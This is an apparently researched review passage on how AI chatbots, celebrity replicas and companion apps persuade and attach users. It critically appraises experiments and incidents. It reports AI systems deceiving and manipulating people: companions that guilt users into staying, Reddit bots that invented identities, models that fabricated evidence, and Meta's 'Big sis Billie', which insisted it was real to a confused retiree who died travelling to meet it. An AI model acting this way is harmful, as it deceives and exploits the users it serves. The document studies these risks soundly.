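Synthetic faces and voices can also reduce a speaker's credibility. For *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) filmed an unknown actor giving a lesson about viruses. In their third experiment, 365 Americans watched either the recording or a deepfake version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Replacing both lowered the message's credibility from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Replacing only the face or only the voice had no clear effect. All groups learned roughly the same amount.

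Viewers weren't very good at spotting the fakes. Just over half of those who saw the fully synthetic version said someone had altered the video, as did 14 per cent of those who saw the untouched recording. Whichever version they watched, people who believed it was altered tended to find it less credible. Suspicion is one possible cause, but poor picture quality alone also seems to lower credibility, since a simple ghosting filter did so in an earlier experiment without a deepfake.

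Wegmann and colleagues made their deepfakes in 2023, and newer ones have fewer flaws. Their actor was also a stranger to viewers, so the experiment measures the loss from using a synthetic presenter but not how a known face would change it. Trust in the person could make up for the loss. Familiarity could also increase the loss, since people who have watched Luo for years will notice when his mouth moves wrongly.

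### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment in which some people hear an argument from a replica of a person they know and others hear the same argument from an unnamed chatbot. The customer-service studies come closest, but their users weren't arguing about anything. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) keeps the message fixed and changes the name, using posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, but its readers are language models playing people with different values. Peng and colleagues found with their digital twins that simulated people can differ systematically from real ones, so they are a poor substitute here.

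A simple experiment could test this. Participants would first rate the claim that the government will avoid a debt crisis, and say how much they know about Dalio and how far they trust him. They would then talk to the same chatbot, randomly labeled with Dalio's name, as a plain "AI assistant", or as an "AI replica" of an invented investor with an equally impressive career. If Dalio's label persuades people more than the assistant label but no more than the invented investor's, they are responding to the credentials, and any plausible expert's label would work as well.

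Another group could talk to a full replica that also copies Dalio's style and opinions. Comparing this group with the one that saw only his name would show how much more persuasive the imitation makes the chatbot than the name alone.

A name can also change the conversation. People who think they are talking to Dalio's replica may ask about his investments, and the model will then give them different information. The researchers could test for this by running the experiment twice, once with a fixed written argument and once as a live chat. If the name had an effect only in the chat, the questions people ask would probably explain it.

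Participants may not believe the identity that researchers give a chatbot. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) tested 790 people with a chatbot that asked for donations and sometimes revealed that it was a bot. What people thought they were talking to affected their donations, whatever identity the chatbot displayed. When the researchers excluded everyone who had doubted the displayed identity, revealing the bot appeared to reduce the chance of a donation. But those who remained were no longer a random sample of each group. It would be better to ask participants what they believed and keep them all in the main comparison.

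The average effect could also hide opposite effects in different people. If Dalio's name moves his admirers four points towards the argument and his detractors four points away, an experiment with equal numbers of each will find no average effect. Using a real person's name would still be very useful to an operator who can choose the audience, or choose a different source person for each user. The researchers therefore need to ask participants how much they trust Dalio before the conversation, so that the chatbot can't influence their answers.

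Researchers should also give some people a sound argument and others an argument with a serious error. If the replica's name makes both equally more persuasive, it increases people's confidence regardless of the argument's quality. If the name helps the bad argument more, people are checking the replica less carefully than they would an unnamed chatbot, and the forgiveness that customers showed Hugh Jackman extends to claims about the world. A second survey a month later would show whether the name's effect fades faster than the argument's, as Hovland and Weiss found.

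Anonymous chatbots have moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, and it would be worth knowing whether a name added 3 more. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, such an experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Hackenburg and colleagues have already recruited far more for a single study, so finding participants may be easier than getting a famous investor's permission for a replica to make bad arguments in his name.

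## Does tailoring the conversation to the user make it more persuasive?

Suppose the operator of a Ray Dalio replica wants to convince a retired teacher that government debt is dangerous. The replica has her age and former job on file, so it could talk about pensions. It could also copy her manner or agree with her about taxes. If it has a record of an earlier chat, it could bring up the savings she lost in 2008. If she objects that Japan has carried more debt for decades, it could answer her objection. Researchers have called all of these personalisation, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

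A chatbot can answer a user's objections without personal data, and any competent chatbot does. The "untailored" chatbots in most experiments therefore already adapt to the user in this way. The experiments usually measure how much it helps to also give the chatbot information about the user.

Information about users is only useful if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an argument about pensions moves older people by 8 points and younger people by 4, while an argument about jobs does the reverse. If the audience is half old and half young, either argument alone moves it by an average of 6 points. A persuader who always picks the better argument for each person averages 8, and one who picks it three times in four averages 7. But a chatbot that makes both arguments to everybody might also get close to 8 without knowing anyone's age.

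### A large effect, later corrected

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that tailoring works. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes arguing online with another participant or with GPT-4, for a side the researchers picked at random. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

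Compared with people who debated an ordinary human opponent, those who debated GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting share. Suppose half of people reach some given level of agreement after debating a human, which makes the odds 1. Raising the odds by 81.2 per cent gives 1.812, and 1.812/2.812 is 64.4 per cent, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If only 10 per cent of people had reached that level after debating a human, the same rise in odds would bring the figure to 16.8 per cent, a gain of less than 7 points.

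In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues also found an average difference of 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 9 per cent of the scale's range. So a newspaper could truthfully report the result as 81 per cent, 14 points or 9 per cent of the scale, and readers would get very different impressions.

These figures compare a tailored GPT-4 with an untailored human, so they mix the effect of tailoring with the effect of talking to GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant too, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

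The evidence was weak even at 0.04, so the correction matters less than it may seem. GPT-4 had only 150 debates with personal data and 150 without. Tailoring raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.9 per cent fall to a 127.6 per cent rise. For something that half of people would do anyway, that is a gain of about 10 percentage points, with a range from slightly below zero to nearly 20. The results are therefore consistent both with no effect and with a larger effect than almost anything else a persuader could try.

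The short messages in this experiment may have favoured tailoring. The researchers limited GPT-4 to an argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, each one or two sentences long. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots seemed to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, which this limit rules out. A persuader with room for only one argument has more to gain from choosing it well. This is speculation, since the experiment didn't vary message length, but it would help explain why studies with longer messages have found so little effect from tailoring.

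### Better than what?

Earlier studies disagreed even more sharply. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that personalised messages were more influential across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, they asked GPT-3 to write an iPhone advert "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants said which they found more effective, then took a personality test.

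More extraverted people tended to prefer the extraverted advert. In a larger repeat with 471 people, those one standard deviation more extraverted than average rated that advert about 0.29 standard deviations higher relative to the quiet one. Openness and conscientiousness had similar but smaller effects, and agreeableness had none. The preferences largely persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities, so this tailoring doesn't seem to depend on secrecy.

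But participants in this study chose between an advert written for people like them and one written for their opposites. Nobody saw a plain advert, so the result could mean that the matched advert was unusually good or that the mismatched one was unusually annoying. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) could distinguish these explanations because it tested all three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote each participant a political message of about 200 words, using up to nine of the person's actual attributes, incorrect attributes, or no personal information. The table gives the effect of each kind of message in percentage points, compared with people who saw no message.

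| Issue | Correctly tailored | Not tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On NATO, the correctly tailored message did almost 5 points better than the wrongly tailored one but almost 3 points worse than the generic one. Without the generic message for comparison, tailoring would have looked successful. On average, the correctly tailored messages didn't differ from either of the other types by enough to rule out chance. Each extra attribute given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

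The tailoring may have been poor. People who received a correctly tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than the others to say their message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, for example by giving every Democrat the argument that suits the average Democrat.

The two studies also measured different things. In their first studies, Matz and colleagues asked people which message seemed more effective, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's opinions on the issue. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, another early paper in favour of tailoring, also asked people to rate how persuasive they found political adverts. People gave higher ratings to adverts that suited their openness to new experiences. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy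 issues* points out that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. Advertisers may still care whether people like a message, but liking is weak evidence that tailoring changes minds.

The clearest evidence against a large benefit from tailoring is in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports two experiments run in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on what schools should teach about controversial subjects. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own view, if they had one. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which knew their background and could answer their objections. The last group had a "motivational interview", in which GPT-4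 asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds.

Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so tailoring might have added one point, but probably not five. The motivational interview, which contained the least information, tended to do worst.

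The conversation did no better than one generic message, which is surprising because it used personal data and replied to what people said. This counts against the idea that chatbots are persuasive because they answer objections, although a short exchange inside a survey leaves little time to object. Better answers did help the online grocer's livestream avatar, perhaps because shoppers had real questions and the answers decided whether they bought.

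These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tailored messages are often more persuasive than mismatched ones, and AI that tailored its messages was more persuasive than humans who didn't. But tailoring gives a model little or no advantage over the same model making its best generic case. The 2025 Science study of almost 77,000 people gave some of its chatbots information about the user and found that this increased persuasion by less than half a point.

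*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes the same pattern in other research. In three of the election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, a later analysis of the conversations suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment compared chatbots that personalised with ones that did not, and the difference was not significant. In a well-known study on talking people out of conspiracy theories, every persuasive conversation was personalised, so the study can't show how much personalisation contributed.

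### Does better data help?

Defenders of tailoring reply that researchers have tailored messages to the wrong facts about people. Yazan and colleagues summarise an argument by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the iPhone study, that demographic tailoring shouldn't work on people who care little about their demographics. A message for "a 45-year-old woman with a degree" is of no special interest to someone who rarely thinks of herself that way. Personality and moral values might be more useful. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that their result was not conclusive and repeated that a benefit might appear with better models or methods.

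Newer experiments have tailored the conversation to some of these other facts. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain about their work, studies and hobbies. Participants then read about an invented city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for some people it related the arguments to their background and told them it was doing so. For a nurse, it might have compared flood sensors to monitors on a hospital ward. For some people it was also warm, using greetings, emojis and praise for their questions.

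The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Referring to people's backgrounds or being warm, each alone, reduced its effect on their confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Doing both left the effect within 4 points of the plain version's, a gap that could be due to chance. The references added about 21 words to an answer but no reason to doubt the experts, and may have diluted the reasons the answer did give. Without warmth, they may also have seemed out of place.

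None of this made much difference to what people decided. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after the chat, whichever version they talked to. No comparison group chatted about something else, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Still, an assistant that had no information about its users seems to have been able to turn them against the experts on a subject they had only just heard of.

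In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot resembles its user. A thousand people in Britain talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers told the model to be either extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the topic, so that they could compare its personality and opinion with each user's.

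Matching the model's personality to the user's had no effect on how much people changed their opinions. Introverts even trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, perhaps because conversation is awkward when both sides are quiet. Whether the model shared the user's opinions mattered much more. People found a model that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed.

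The second finding is partly expected, because a chatbot can't do much to convert someone who already agrees with it. Some of the movement may also not be persuasion. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like a shift towards a chatbot that argued the other way. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so it can't separate this effect from persuasion. It does show that persuasiveness ratings can be higher where actual persuasion is lower, which is another reason to be careful with studies that rely on ratings.

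This creates a conflict for a replica's operator between pleasing users and persuading them. A replica that agrees with each subscriber will probably seem wiser and warmer, and may sell more subscriptions. It will also be a less accurate replica, unless the real person shares every subscriber's opinions. An operator who wants to change users' minds has to let the replica disagree with them at some point, though agreeing on other subjects first might make them more willing to listen. Eder and colleagues didn't test that strategy, since their chats were short and each covered a single topic.

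Tailoring could also help a chatbot choose which lies to tell. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and recorded how often their opinions moved towards the model's position. This happened in 43 per cent of plain debates, 34 per cent when the model had the person's demographics and personality, 44 per cent when it could invent statistics and sources, and 51 per cent when it had the personal details and could also invent evidence.

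In the combined version, one copy of the model first inferred what the user might care about. In one debate, it noted that a teacher with a master's degree probably valued diverse perspectives. A second copy then invented statistics to suit those values, and a third wrote the reply. The debates cost less than half a cent each. The method is plausible, but the four versions could easily be equally persuasive, because each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 17 points. The combined version was also the only one that planned its replies in private, which might have helped even without tailoring or invented statistics.

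None of these experiments gave a chatbot the kind of data a companion service holds, such as two years of someone's private conversations. Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that some hard-to-obtain fact about a person would make tailoring more persuasive. For example, a user's account of why she stopped trusting banks is a better guide to her views on debt than her age and party. It is uncertain whether a model could use such details well. Some of Shi and colleagues' replicas brought up remembered details in the wrong place, and a persuader that did this might unsettle people instead of persuading them.

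### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something closer to this on people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

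For the tailored comments, one language model read the person's past Reddit posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another used these guesses to write a reply. The generic comments were based only on the post, and a third set came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft paper, the tailored comments earned deltas about 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and the fine-tuned ones 9 per cent. Ordinary users' comments earned them about 3 per cent of the time.

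The gap between 18% and 3%, which many news reports concentrated on, isn't a fair comparison because the figure for ordinary users includes people who dashed off a sentence or arrived after the discussion was over. The tailored and generic comments are easier to compare, and they differ by one percentage point, so the most notorious attempt at tailored persuasion provides almost no evidence that the tailoring worked.

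The AI accounts also invented identities, posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. A reader might reasonably give special weight to what a rape survivor says about rape. These identities weren't copied from real people, but they make it impossible to say how much of the comments' success was due to their arguments. They also mean that some people changed their minds partly because of invented experiences.

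The researchers never asked these people for consent, and their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given it. The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging. It had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers said the work was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university later issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

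Ethical problems aside, the results are weak evidence. They come from a draft that no journal has published. People who post on r/changemyview have volunteered to have their minds changed, which most people haven't. Users award deltas publicly, and may give them for thoughtful comments as well as for real changes of opinion. Nobody asked the posters what they believed before and after the exchange. The experiment does show that AI accounts can operate for months on a forum whose users enjoy spotting bad arguments, and that those users' post histories were enough to build profiles of them.

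### Rehearsing on replicas of the audience

A persuader could also use personal data to build replicas of the people it wants to persuade and practise on them. Jeremy Allaire's employees already do this on a small scale with his replica. A campaign could simulate thousands of voters, test hundreds of messages overnight and send only the best. This would work as long as the simulated voters preferred the same messages as real voters, even if they reacted less strongly.

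Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested ways to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, such as using less plastic. They tried seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions, then tested the best four on three groups: real Americans, simulated copies of those Americans, and "synthetic" people with invented profiles. The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, although three groups of about 1,200 would make 3,600. After exclusions, 1,129 participants were human.

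An untailored chat barely changed the real people but had a much larger effect on the simulated ones. Support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the humans, 5 among their copies and 10 among the synthetic people. Intentions to behave in greener ways rose by 0.7, 11 and 19 points respectively. The copies' results were closer to the humans' than the synthetic people's were, but they still exaggerated the effect on intentions about fifteenfold.

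An exaggeration would be harmless if the simulation still ranked the strategies correctly, but those that did better with synthetic people tended, if anything, to do worse with humans. The correlations were around −0.9 for two of the beliefs measured, though with only four strategies to compare, even correlations this strong could be chance. They therefore don't show that a campaign should do the opposite of what its simulation recommends. Still, the simulation didn't identify a winning strategy. One of the strategies it had eliminated, giving people scientific information, is close to the approach that worked best on real people in the 2025 Science study.

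The same experiment also tested tailoring, and the results for real people were again disappointing. The personalised chatbot spent the first two of its five rounds asking about things like age, hobbies and location. It did no better overall than the one that went straight to its arguments. Getting to know someone leaves less time for arguments, and in a short conversation that loss may outweigh the benefit.

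Simulated people probably change their minds too easily because the models behind them tend to agree with others. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 language models to imitate 341 people from an earlier experiment. The original participants rated whether a political statement was true, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. The models, which were given each person's demographics and personality, changed their answers more than the humans had. Eleven of the 12 also moved more consistently towards the other people's ratings.

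The models were also poor at guessing each person's initial view. The best model's guesses had a correlation of 0.31 with people's initial ratings. That is higher than the correlation for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which were tested on a much wider range of questions, but a persuader who doesn't know what someone believes will have trouble rehearsing how to change their mind. All 12 were open models that the researchers could run on their own computers, and the strongest current models might do better.

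One remedy is to give the simulated people reasons for their opinions. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, October 2026) presents a test with 1,000 invented characters, five for each of 200 topics. In its example, two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first, but the second needs to hear that somebody else will do the work.

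These characters were much harder to persuade. The most elaborate of three persuasion methods succeeded with 37 per cent of them, compared with 89 to 100 per cent on three older tests. Part of the difference is that Zhuang and colleagues counted a success only if the character accepted the point with no remaining conditions. But a simulated audience that agrees nine times out of ten is no use for identifying weak arguments.

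Being harder to persuade doesn't make the characters realistic, because the success rate depended heavily on which model played them and judged the outcome. The 37 per cent came from using DeepSeek in both roles. With GPT-5 nano, the same method succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and with a Qwen model only 10 per cent, although the characters' life stories were identical and DeepSeek wrote the persuasive messages in every case.

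The three persuasion methods ranked in the same order with all three models, which is more encouraging for using such a test to choose between methods. Human readers also found the characters' personal reasons easier to recognise than those in one of the older tests. But the success rates come entirely from conversations between models, and Doudkin and colleagues' strategies also looked good in simulation but not when tested with real people.

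Rehearsal can work when it draws on how real people have reacted. In the 2025 Science study, a model that had learned from conversations with human participants made open models more persuasive by choosing among their draft replies. A campaign could similarly survey a few thousand people, use their reactions to correct its simulation, and test the winning message on a few thousand more. This would cost much more than an overnight simulation, but the campaign would also learn whether it needed a different message for each voter or one good message for everybody.

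## What happens when the conversation becomes a relationship?

In most persuasion experiments, people talk to a chatbot only once, but a replica's users can come back every evening, and each visit could renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. The replica may also become something like a friend. People often take a friend's advice without asking for evidence, and agree to a friend's request because refusing would feel unkind.

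Chatbots have advantages in making friends, since they answer at any hour and rarely criticise. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how the bond builds. Users feel that the chatbot won't judge them, and its affirming replies encourage them to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and makes them rely on it. When Replika, an app that despite its name mostly offers invented companions, removed erotic role-play, users reacted with something like grief, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recount in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Somebody who fears losing a companion might pay to keep it, or do what it asks.

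Some of this influence is deserved. A man whose back pain eased after a month of the Schwarzenegger replica's exercises has good reason to trust its next suggestion. But users rarely get such clear feedback, and without it people may go on trusting a bad adviser, as Jones and colleagues found. If trust grows only because the chats are pleasant, an operator can use that trust to promote bad advice as easily as good advice.

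### A bond that exists before the first message

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in 1956 to describe how audiences felt about radio and television performers. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose host spoke to each listener as if he were her sweetheart. She couldn't hear him, so nothing he said could change what she said next. But a fan who has felt for years that he knows a singer can now tell a chatbot replica of her about his day and get an answer.

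*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who talked to a chatbot called Gackt, presumably named after the Japanese singer, about a real-life romance and then proposed, "Let's date instead." The same person was sad to be confiding in an AI, because it felt like having no one else. The study also found that people who grew attached to a companion by confiding in it could become distressed when it replied unexpectedly. This risk may be greater with celebrity replicas than with most companions, because users come to them with firm expectations.

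*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the outset, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent on it. This suggests that initial feelings may matter, and a fan would bring both trust and attraction to a replica. But the trial didn't assign these feelings at random, and its chatbot wasn't imitating anyone.

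There are also signs that the bond doesn't transfer so easily. Lou Shipley's students, for example, received his replica poorly. It is still a guess that a fan's affection for a person carries over to a machine the fan knows is a copy.

### A month of daily chats

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of attachment so far. In it, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts to vary how strongly the chatbot sought one with its users. Warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, while cold ones were formal and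 distant.

The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | 0.2 |

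People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They also felt less understood over time. At the end, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28 per cent of that group said goodbye.

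Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. They estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, which is based on trends in people's ratings over a month and doesn't show that any of them had trouble stopping. But the warm versions also produced no measurable improvement in loneliness, mood or wellbeing over that month, so the extra attachment didn't seem to do people any good.

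People became most attached to a moderately warm version and less attached to the warmest, which some may have found too much. Commercial developers seem to be moving toward the most effective level of warmth on their own. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model was a little more than halfway from neutral to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

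Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier chats made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed the memory, and it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, but most of its other effects were close to zero. Participants felt that the warm versions knew them better, even when those versions had no memory of them. Tailoring again had less effect than expected, and these results suggest that a replica may not need to know much about its users for them to feel known.

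The trial measured attachment rather than persuasion, but two results bear on influence. In the first week, the reliance score, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, was 7 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics. By the fourth week the gap was 10 points. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. They weren't debating the question, but the program behaved as if it were conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect on this belief, so the change seems to have come from repeated use.

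### A week of texting with two strangers

Romance-baiting scammers rely on this kind of slow influence. They befriend or court a victim by text for weeks or months, then talk them into a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking survivors whom syndicates had forced to do the texting. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily for work such as translation. None described an AI that built the trust by itself from start to finish, and forced labour was still cheaper.

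In one study, 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. Both partners tried to build a friendship and avoided romance. Afterwards the volunteers answered questions about trust and connection, and they gave the AI higher scores overall (P = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust (P = 0.004), while its lead on reliability could have been chance (P = 0.076). The volunteers also sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

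On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 per cent) said yes to the AI and about four (18 per cent) said yes to the human. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people said yes to both. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, then six people said yes only to the AI and nobody said yes only to the human. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If just two people said yes to both, the split would be eight to two, and that probability would rise to 11 per cent.

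The comparison favored the AI in some ways. The people it was compared with were university staff who had six hours of training, chatted as part of their normal duties, and lacked a scammer's experience. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, and some people would rather have the productivity app. Ten of the 32 volunteers who started the study dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

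The study also can't show how much the week of friendship contributed, because nobody asked a similar group to install the app on the first day. One volunteer said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Still, these friendships may have only just begun, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular contact to form.

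The volunteers were deceived about what they were talking to, so the result is weak evidence about a replica like Digital Ray, whose users know what it is. It is more relevant to an unauthorised replica that claims to be the source person. Human scammers already pose as famous people and court their victims over long periods. In January 2025 a Frenchwoman told the broadcaster TF1 that she had lost €830,000 to people posing as the actor Brad Pitt. A chatbot replica could run such a scam without a human operator, but there is no documented case of this.

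### Making it hard to say goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users when they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o simulated the users, exchanging four rounds of messages with a companion and then sending a line such as "It's time for me to head out." In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, produced no such replies.

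The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
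| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper's headline claim is that these tactics boost engagement by up to 14 times, but the multiple is that large only because hardly anyone wrote anything after a polite farewell. The best tactic extended conversations by 82 seconds. At CarynAI's price of a dollar a minute, that would still bring in about $1.36 per goodbye.

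People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, and because the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Guilt, which the pleading seems designed to produce, explained none of the effect.

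These results are weaker evidence about relationships than they first appear. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on even a slight acquaintance. But fifteen minutes is too short to form a friendship, and curiosity depends on friendship less than the other tactics do. Guilt ought to be more powerful coming from a companion of two years, or from a replica of someone the user has admired since childhood. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but didn't test it.

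The market may discourage the crudest tactics. When 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, the pleading and the arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to say they would abandon the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing had neither effect and kept people longest, so an operator who wanted to hold users without annoying them would have good reason to use it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who perceive manipulative intent become less curious to hear the rest, which gives users some defence.

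### Big sis Billie

The best-known death connected with a celebrity-linked chatbot followed a much shorter acquaintance than this would suggest. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, set out for New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger and whom he took for a real woman. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, tells the story from the transcripts and interviews with his family.

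The version of Billie that Wongbandue talked to does not seem to fit the definition of a replica of the model Kendall Jenner. Even the original, "Billie, the big sis", was an invented older sister with Jenner's face, which Meta launched in collaboration with Jenner in the autumn of 2023. It was one of 28 AI characters, many with celebrity partners, whose profiles Meta deleted in less than a year. Meta kept a variant of Billie on Messenger, with the same opening line and a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman. Wongbandue talked to this variant, which Meta said "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

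Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He told the chatbot about the stroke and said he was confused. At first he addressed it as a sister, but it flirted, said its feelings went beyond "just sisterly love", and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

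His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. He left that evening with a suitcase, hurrying to catch a train, and fell near a car park in New Brunswick. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, next to the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

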